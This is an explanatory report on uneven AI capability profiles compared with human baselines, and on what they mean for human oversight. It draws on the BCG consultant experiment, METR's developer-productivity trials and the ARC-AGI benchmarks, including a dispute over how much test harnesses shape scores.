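# Evidence that AI capabilities are uneven relative to human abilities

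## Uneven capability profiles and why they matter for human oversight

Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date, outperform experts on some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy, and it is often hard to tell beforehand which tasks are which. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Four days later, Google DeepMind published a test on which leading models sometimes miscounted the coffee mugs in a picture. This unevenness matters for human oversight because a person who is weaker than a model at most tasks may still be able to catch its mistakes on the rest.

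This contrast needs qualifying, because a person and a model produced the proof together and the failures on elementary questions are occasional. Mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge chose the line of attack and credits Claude with the crucial steps, writing that near the end it "far outpaced me". To test models on easier problems, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, grouped 544 elementary questions into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a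 single try. When a family counted only if the model got all four variants right on all four tries, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%.

### Profiles, and three comparisons that people confuse

A capability profile is a system's or person's levels of performance across many kinds of task. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks, under stated conditions. An AI system has a jagged profile if it scores above the human baseline on at least one task and below it on at least one other.

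By contrast, a system S is uniformly weaker than A if it scores no higher than A on any task (sᵢ ≤ aᵢ for every i) and lower on most of them.

Much of the argument about AI and people mixes up comparisons that have little to do with one another. One is between AI alone and a person. In 2025, for instance, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, count this result among the best documented because outsiders certified it. Another comparison is between a person with AI and a person without it. The Riemann proof is an example, and it doesn't show what Claude would have done without Alpöge. A strong model also doesn't guarantee a strong team. Margondai and colleagues conclude from experiments on human-AI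 collaboration that naively combining a person and an AI often produces worse results than the stronger of the two would alone.

The remaining comparison sets one model against another, as leaderboards do, and involves no people at all. Many experiments on oversight are of this sort too. An overseer is whoever judges, corrects or supplies training labels for an AI's work, and in weak-to-strong training, for example, researchers let a small model label data for a larger one in place of a human overseer. Whether such a small-model labeler is a good substitute depends on the shape of its profile, as an invented example makes plain. Suppose that two models and a person each answer 100 questions on each of three abilities, with these numbers correct:

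| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 90 | 80 | 40 |
| Small model | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Person | 50 | 60 | 85 |

The small model is weaker than the large one in all three abilities. If a manager could assign each task to whichever partner was better at it, pairing the large model with the small one would still give scores of 90, 80 and 40. Pairing the large model with the person would raise the third score to 85.

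The small model might still be slightly useful. On ability 1, the large model misses ten questions, and the small model may get a few of those right, though someone would have to know which ones. The scores don't guarantee this, because all 60 of the small model's correct answers could be among the 90 questions the large model gets right. The person is in much the same position as the small model on abilities 1 and 2. But on ability 3, the person gets 85 questions right and the large model gets 40, so the person must correctly answer at least 45 questions that the large model misses. An experiment that used the small model as a stand-in for the person would therefore be roughly right about the first two abilities and badly wrong about the third.

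Averaging the scores would hide these differences. The means are 70 for the large model, 65 for the person and about 43 for the small model, so the person would look like a somewhat better version of the small model.

Only the order of scores within each column matters in this example. The 90 in the first column cannot be meaningfully compared with the 85 in the third, because test scores are not units of ability. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* illustrates this with a maths test, in which a rise from a 50% to a 73% to an 88% chance of outscoring someone is not a gain of one and then two units of mathematical ability.

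Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, get part of the way round this by using the spread of human scores as the measuring stick. For each task they take the model's score xᵢ, subtract the human mean μᵢ and divide by the human standard deviation σᵢ:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across tasks. Extreme z-scores are first capped, for example at three standard deviations, so that one vastly superhuman score does not swamp the rest. In an example with only two tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human mean on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the mean, and the index fell to 0.91.

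Two tasks are far too few to characterize a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to show the method. But they illustrate how a model can be uneven without being worse than people at any task tested. Gemini 3 Pro's index is well above zero, yet it beats the human mean on both tasks, so on these two its profile is no longer jagged in the sense defined above. For oversight, whether a model is better than people at some tasks and worse at others matters more than how uneven it is. A very uneven model could still outperform people on every task, and its weak spots would then give a human overseer no advantage.

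### Choosing the human baseline

Whether a crossing exists depends on the human baseline hᵢ, which researchers have considerable freedom in choosing. In 2021 OpenAI tested a model on basic word problems and its researchers wrote that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. Children aged nine to twelve who took the test scored 60% and the model scored 55%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. The model was therefore five points behind the children who took the test, but 45 points behind the hypothetical student.

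Evaluators face a similar choice between comparing AI with the typical person and with the best of a panel. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of novel visual puzzles, essentially every puzzle was solved by at least one person, but only 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded, according to Margondai and colleagues. A system that scored 80% would do better than the typical attempt but worse than the panel. The panel's score combines its members' successes, so it may exceed what any one of them could achieve. Some tests set the human score at 100% without measuring it, on the grounds that people routinely perform the tasks.

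Comparisons between AI and human experts can depend on the experts' working conditions. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues, as doctors normally would on difficult cases. Time limits can also reverse a result. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

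Tools also complicate the comparison on the AI side. Morris and colleagues compare a model without tools to unaided people, and acknowledge that in practice both would have calculators, search engines and code. A model's harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act, can raise its score substantially, so a comparison should state what each side could use.

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests AI models on questions chosen because people find them easy. At least three of four independent raters answered each of the original questions correctly, and the designers kept only questions that at least one of five trial models had got wrong at least once. Although this selection favours people, Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the raters averaged 90.8% on single attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra,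 the best of the 18 models, scored 97.8%.

Any human lead would have to appear on the stricter score, which counts a family only if all sixteen answers are right. Astra got 92.4% of families right by this measure. A person with the raters' 90.8% accuracy whose errors fell at random would get only about a fifth of families right (0.908 to the sixteenth power is 0.21). But errors do not fall at random. The same calculation would give Astra 70%, well below its actual score, so its mistakes must cluster in a few families. Human mistakes may cluster even more, so people would need to take the test under the same rule to show whether they have a lead.

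Even the amount of learning behind a performance is open to dispute. After the Riemann proof, the AI researcher Yann LeCun objected to talk of superintelligence, noting that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while fully autonomous driving still does not exist. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes one reply, that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training. Both counts are defensible, but they give very different baselines for human learning.

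Equal scores may also mean different things for people and models. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, points out that designers of human tests such as the bar exam assume candidates have not memorized large parts of the internet. A pass may predict much less about a model's competence than about a lawyer's.

The most useful baseline for oversight would be the performance of the people who will do the overseeing, with the tools and time their job allows, but researchers rarely measure this. An average-adult baseline does little to show whether a specialist can review AI-written code, and an expert baseline overstates what an ordinary user will notice.

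### Where the idea comes from

The observation is older than language models. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that machines could excel at tasks people find intellectually hard while struggling with seemingly basic ones such as perception. He attributed this to how much computation each kind of task needs. The image of a jagged edge dates from 2023, when a paper on an experiment with management consultants described a "jagged technological frontier" in which AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem about as difficult. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* traces the phrase from that experiment through the blog of Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the paper, to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

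In *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2024 social media post, Karpathy presented the term as his own coinage. O'Toole, in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, thinks the 2023 paper probably inspired it. Karpathy's examples were models that could solve complex mathematical problems but answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or that could identify thousands of species of dogs and flowers but couldn't tell whether two circles overlap. He contrasted this with people, in whom many abilities are "highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood". This correlation lets an employer infer one skill from another. Nobody thinks to check whether someone who can prove theorems can also compare two decimals, because they almost certainly can.

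People's abilities are uneven too, so Karpathy's contrast between people and models is one of degree. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025), a blog post on the neuroscience of talent, accepts that human cognitive abilities correlate heavily but emphasizes how sharply they diverge at the extremes, as in people who are brilliant in many fields but bad at mathematics. Morris and colleagues also accept that people are uneven, and therefore measure models against groups of people. By their measure, a model with the typical human pattern of strengths and weaknesses would count as smooth, whatever its overall level. Current models differ in having weaknesses that our experience with people would not lead us to expect.

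### The two questions

Experts disagree about whether the gaps will close as models improve. Karpathy did not consider the failures of 2024 fundamental and expected further work on training to remove them. Many of them have since disappeared, and the economist Alex Imas told Metz, in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026), that "the valleys in the technology are closing". Frontier models made significant progress within six months on the exam with the coffee mugs, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is less optimistic. Mitchell quotes him as saying that models generalize dramatically worse than people and that this is "a very fundamental thing". If he is right, developers can fix each weakness that someone points out, but new ones will keep appearing elsewhere. Morris and colleagues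 also expect jaggedness to last, though they allow that it may be an artefact of the present stage.

Human strengths help people oversee AI only if they lie in the areas where the model makes errors. The Riemann proof is encouraging in one respect, because people could judge what had to be proved without being able to follow the proof itself. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, according to the mathematician James Maynard, no human yet fully understands the proof. Mathematicians could still establish within a day that it was correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, and several separate programs checked the steps.

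That division of labour was possible because a formal proof is a verifiable task, meaning that a program can automatically check whether it succeeded. Much of the work that people will want to oversee has no such checker. Overseers of that work have to find errors on their own or with help from other AI systems, and being more reliable than the model at counting coffee mugs does not help them find an error in a legal brief.

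## Field experiments with consultants and programmers

In two sets of randomized experiments, skilled people used AI on work they already knew well. Management consultants with access to OpenAI's model GPT-4 did much better than those without it on a series of product-development tasks, but worse on a business case. Experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it, but believed it had saved them time. These experiments compare people with AI to people without it, so they provide only indirect evidence of how AI alone compares with people, and more direct evidence of whether users can tell where a model is weak.

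### The consultant experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name. The researchers ran it in 2023, released a working paper that September, and published the peer-reviewed version in *Organization Science* in March 2026. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), mostly early in their careers. The researchers randomly assigned 385 of them to develop a product and the other 373 to solve a business case.

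Each consultant first did a similar task without AI to measure their skill. A second random assignment then decided whether they did the main task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts. Performance could affect annual bonuses, so the consultants had a reason to try.

The product group had 90 minutes to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, working through 18 tasks such as dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The other group advised the chief executive of a fictional clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet alone seemed to settle the question, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that anyone who just pasted the materials into GPT-4 would tend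 to get a wrong recommendation.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Product tasks** | | | |
| Share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Business case** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

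On the product tasks, the two AI groups together completed 12.2% more tasks than the group without AI and reached the last one 25.1% sooner, according to both the working paper and the published version. The gain in quality is about 32% in the published version, as Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) notes. It was about 40% in the working paper, and MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* still uses that number.

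Even the published figure depends on who graded the answers. Business students, whose grades produced the 32%, scored the AI-assisted answers 30% to 34% higher. Design students with experience in footwear scored them 36% to 39% higher. When GPT-4 did the grading, the gain was only 17% to 19%. This was partly because GPT-4 gave the consultants who worked without AI an average of 7.1, compared with 4.4 from the business students, so a similar gain in points was a smaller percentage. The AI-assisted work scored higher in every case, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

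According to Harvard Business School, consultants in the bottom half on the initial task improved by 31% with AI, while those in the top half improved by 11%. Part of this difference may be a statistical artefact, because the gains are measured against the same people's initial scores, and people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next, with or without help. Weaker performers also do not always gain more from AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite an experiment with small businesses in Kenya in which AI advice helped the stronger entrepreneurs and hurt the weaker ones.

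On the business case, 84% of the consultants without AI made the correct recommendation, compared with 65% of those with AI. The published abstract describes the AI users as "19% less likely" to be correct, but the gap is 19 percentage points, which makes them about 23% less likely. Wrong recommendations were more than twice as common with AI (35%, compared with 16%).

Training in how to write better prompts seems to have made consultants less accurate. Of the trained consultants, 60% got the case right, compared with 71% of those who had GPT-4 without training. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but there is no sign that training helped consultants avoid the model's mistake. The trained consultants also spent the least time on the case, which fits Dell'Acqua and colleagues' explanation that people relied too heavily on the AI's output.

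### What one hard case can show

The researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the experiment shows that such tasks existed but not how common they were. They went through several rounds of pretesting and acknowledged in the working paper that GPT-4's abilities made a suitable task difficult to design. Such tasks may therefore have been rare in consulting work in 2023.

The design also shows only part of GPT-4's capability profile. On the business case, most unaided consultants succeeded where the model tended to fail, which is the kind of human advantage that a jagged profile requires. But the study didn't compare the consultants' product plans with plans written by GPT-4 alone, so the model may have been better than the consultants at those tasks, or it may only have helped them work faster and write better.

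The gains on one assignment also cannot be compared with the losses on the other, because different people did the two assignments, and the graders scored one on a scale and marked the other right or wrong. The researchers registered their design and main outcomes in advance, but not the idea of a jagged frontier, which is best read as an interpretation of two contrasting results.

The model is also old. Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that a new model can succeed at a task that earlier models failed, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the business case on a model from 2025 or 2026. A current model might well notice the clues in the interviews. The finding more likely to last is that many consultants went along with a plausible wrong answer in their own field.

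### METR's trial with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI makes experienced programmers faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the study with 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code is public. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

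Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed on each task. It was allowed on 136 of the 246 tasks, and on those developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Defining the tasks before the coin flip mattered because AI can make programmers look more productive by producing longer code or splitting the same work into more pieces.

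Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

S = (expected time with AI allowed / expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative S means AI saves time. They estimated S at 0.19, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for this.

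The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they needed 71 minutes with AI for a task that takes an hour by hand. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked background knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. AI also slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The trial was too small to establish any one of these causes.

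The slowdown does not mean that the models were worse programmers than the developers, because a person can lose time correcting useful but incomplete work. In early tests, AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation and tests. The slowdown also does not mean that AI slows programmers down in general. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found a 56% speed-up when programmers used AI to write a very basic web server. Models may be good at writing small, self-contained programs and poor at changing large projects with many unwritten rules, which would fit both results, but the two experiments also used different models and participants.

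### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the researchers no longer trusted the method by February 2026. The raw results now pointed towards a speed-up. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time needed by 18% for returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero.

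The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back certain tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that he believed AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. If he was right, the trial was missing tasks on which AI cut the time by 90%.

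METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people further. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once, or turned to another task while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR concludes that the raw figures probably understate the speed-up. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers were holding back tasks on which AI really would have saved a lot of time. That assumption is open to some doubt, because developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI helped them on average. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the new data as suggesting that recent models speed developers up materially, but the original post is more cautious and calls the data "only very weak evidence"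 for the size of the increase. AI may well have gone from slowing these developers down to speeding them up within a year, but the two trials cannot establish by how much.

One remedy is to give everyone the same task, so that no one can hold tasks back. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everyone had an AI model, the pilot cannot show how either model compares with working unaided.

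### Judging where AI helps

In the consultant experiment, people with access to GPT-4 could ignore its recommendation, and in METR's first trial, programmers allowed to use AI could still write all the code by hand. Someone who knew exactly where the model was weak would therefore have done little worse with access than without it. Since both groups did worse with access, some of them probably relied on AI in the wrong places. Some programmers also found it easier to work with AI and may have accepted a slower pace in return, but that would not explain why the programmers believed afterwards that they had been faster.

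The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, but they misjudged the difference AI made. They had reported the working times themselves, so their overall impression conflicted with their own records. One possible reason is that a programmer almost never does the same task both with and without AI, and so cannot compare the two times. Nate Rush, a co-author, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain the gap.

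More recent self-reports call for the same caution. In late 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Over the preceding year, the company's scores on an index of AI tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, though this measures something different from staff productivity. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence, because large individual gains need not speed up a whole company by the same amount and because the employees had put little effort into their estimates.

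Practice does not seem to fix the problem quickly. In METR's first trial, developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) suggests that learning might be slow if a model's reliability varies sharply between tasks that look alike, because its success on one task then reveals little about the next. Users who learn that the model is usually right may trust it on tasks where it is unreliable. Dell'Acqua and colleagues similarly suggest that excellent results on some of the consultants' tasks could encourage people to trust the model on neighbouring ones.

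The quality of the writing also gives little warning that an answer is wrong. In the consultant experiment, graders who had not been told the right answer scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. Correct recommendations written without AI averaged about 6 out of 10. Incorrect ones written with AI averaged roughly 7, based on the estimated effect of AI on wrong answers. That estimate depends on a comparison with only about 20 consultants who got the case wrong without AI. Still, a manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would often have preferred a wrong one.

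The same case is somewhat encouraging about oversight, because 65% of the consultants who had GPT-4 still reached the right answer, even though the researchers had built the case to mislead the model. But 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, so a baseline measured on people working alone can overstate how reliably they will catch a model's mistakes, even in their own field.

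## Puzzles most people can solve: the ARC tests

The consultants and programmers knew their fields well, and their models had been trained on a lot of business writing and code. The ARC tests, named after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, use puzzles on which such knowledge should help very little. For several years they were the clearest example of a task that ordinary people could do and frontier models could not. By September 2026 the best models appeared to outscore the average human tester on all three versions, though people disagree about how much of this is due to the models themselves.

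### A new rule for every puzzle

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. He argued that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not in how well it performs any particular task. Each puzzle therefore has its own rule, which the test-taker must infer from a few examples. The puzzles are coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and require only basic ideas, such as that objects hold together or that a shape has an inside and an outside. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that memorized answers are useless because every puzzle is unique, and that a few examples are not enough for the statistical pattern-matching that models do on large amounts of data.

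In a made-up puzzle of the simplest kind, the test-taker sees three pairs of "before" and "after" grids. In the first pair, the inside of a red square outline on a black background turns yellow. In the second, two red outlines, one of them L-shaped, both turn yellow inside. In the third, a closed outline turns yellow inside, but the outline next to it, which has a gap, stays empty. The test-taker then gets a fourth "before" grid, with outlines of new shapes and sizes, and has to produce the "after" grid cell by cell. Most people would soon see that the rule is to fill every closed shape with yellow. The third pair rules out the simpler guess that every red outline gets filled.

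AI models scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 for years, until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests. Scores rose quickly once developers built models that reason at length before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of 100 private puzzles for $2,680, or about $27 a puzzle. Several models now score 98.5%.

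People do not get every puzzle right either. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an independent study of 1,729 crowd-workers who took ARC-AGI-1. They averaged 76% on its training puzzles and 64% on its public evaluation puzzles. But 99% of the evaluation puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to them.

### ARC-AGI-2 and its human testers

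ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, which may involve several steps or depend on what a symbol stands for. People need about five minutes on average for one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The median attempt is shorter, at 2.2 minutes, according to Margondai and colleagues.

ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 people without special training. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. The average tester scored about 60%, and 62% of all attempts succeeded.

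The two-solver rule is easier to meet than it may sound. If ten people each had an independent 62% chance of solving a puzzle, fewer than two would solve it in only about one case in a thousand. A group can therefore "solve 100%" of a test even if each member fails nearly four puzzles in ten, especially when the designers discard puzzles that too few people solved.

It is also unclear how well the testers represent people in general. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes them as "typical humans off the street", but the LessWrong post says they were not a random or otherwise representative sample. People who sign up for a session of puzzles may be better at them than average, in which case 60% would be too high for the general public.

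AI scores on ARC-AGI-2 passed this average by a wide margin in just over a year. The 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's results page.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | o3 (medium reasoning effort) | 3.0% |
| 2025 | NVARC, winner of the annual competition | 24% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |
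| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| | Average human tester | about 60% |

The competition entry ran under strict limits on computing power, so its 24% score shows what a small system could do, not the best possible in 2025.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static grids with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover by trial and error that the grid is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and the screen changes only when the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

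ARC Prize scores an AI system by how many actions it needs compared with people who are playing for the first time. Suppose that h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI takes. The score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Because the ratio is squared, an AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a run once the AI has used five times the human number of actions on a level, by which point the level would be worth at most 4%.

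Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. A system that plays the first three levels as efficiently as the baseline and then gets stuck therefore scores 40% (6/15). One that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. A low score can mean that a system never worked out the game or that it worked it out slowly.

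The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so the highest possible total is 100%. To reach it, a system must finish every level and be at least as efficient overall as the human baseline in each game. Extra efficiency on one level can make up for a shortfall on another.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels without having played it before. A typical person may not be able to finish every game.

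The testers were members of the public who came to a centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved, and asked them to stop after about 20 minutes on any one game. 486 people made 2,893 attempts on 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants for the final set of 135 games. ARC Prize left out some sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, which probably raises the human scores a little.

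Estimates of an ordinary player's score differ widely. Alberto writes in the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%. OpenAI used the official game logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48%, apparently on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but its figure is plausible. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. A person who gives up halfway through a game also gets nothing for the remaining levels, which carry the most weight.

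ARC Prize has also changed the baseline. At launch it was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the best AI score was 0.37%. The baseline is now the median player, rounded towards the slower player when the number of players is even. ARC Prize says in its documentation that this better reflects typical proficient play. In the April revision of the paper, the best launch score is 0.50%. The change makes little difference to scores this low, but it matters for later claims that a model has matched people, because the median player is easier to match than the second-best.

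| Date | System | ARC-AGI-3 score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | not stated |
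| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | not stated |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.0% | not stated |
| | Average human tester | 48% (OpenAI's estimate) | |

"Standard" is the minimal harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models. The Provider Adapter lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize's results page does not list the harness used for the November scores. It lists GPT-6 Astra at 99.95%, which fits the Provider Adapter result and not the Standard one, so the November scores probably come from the Provider Adapter too.

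Smaller models do much worse than the best large ones on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 61.3% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, at or above the level of the average tester, but 2.8% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. If OpenAI's estimate of 48% for people is roughly right, people do much better on these games than small models and worse than the best large ones. An experiment that used a small model as a labeler in place of a person would then badly underestimate the person's ability on this kind of task. However, the harness may explain some of the small models' difficulty, because it made a large difference for bigger ones.

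### Did the model or the harness close the gap?

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argues that ARC Prize's official harness lowered the scores of OpenAI's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by discarding its private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

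OpenAI instead let the model keep its reasoning and summarize its history when it grew long, as its commercial products do. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unfair to Opus 5, whose score comes from private games that ARC Prize made harder than the public ones.

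Chollet replied that a harness must not be custom-made for the test or contain knowledge of its format. General settings that any customer can use are acceptable, in his view, even if they differ between companies, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September, it therefore used both harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the 55 games in the "semi-private" set, which it keeps unpublished for testing commercial models:

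| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that Astra scored higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. It also criticizes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses.

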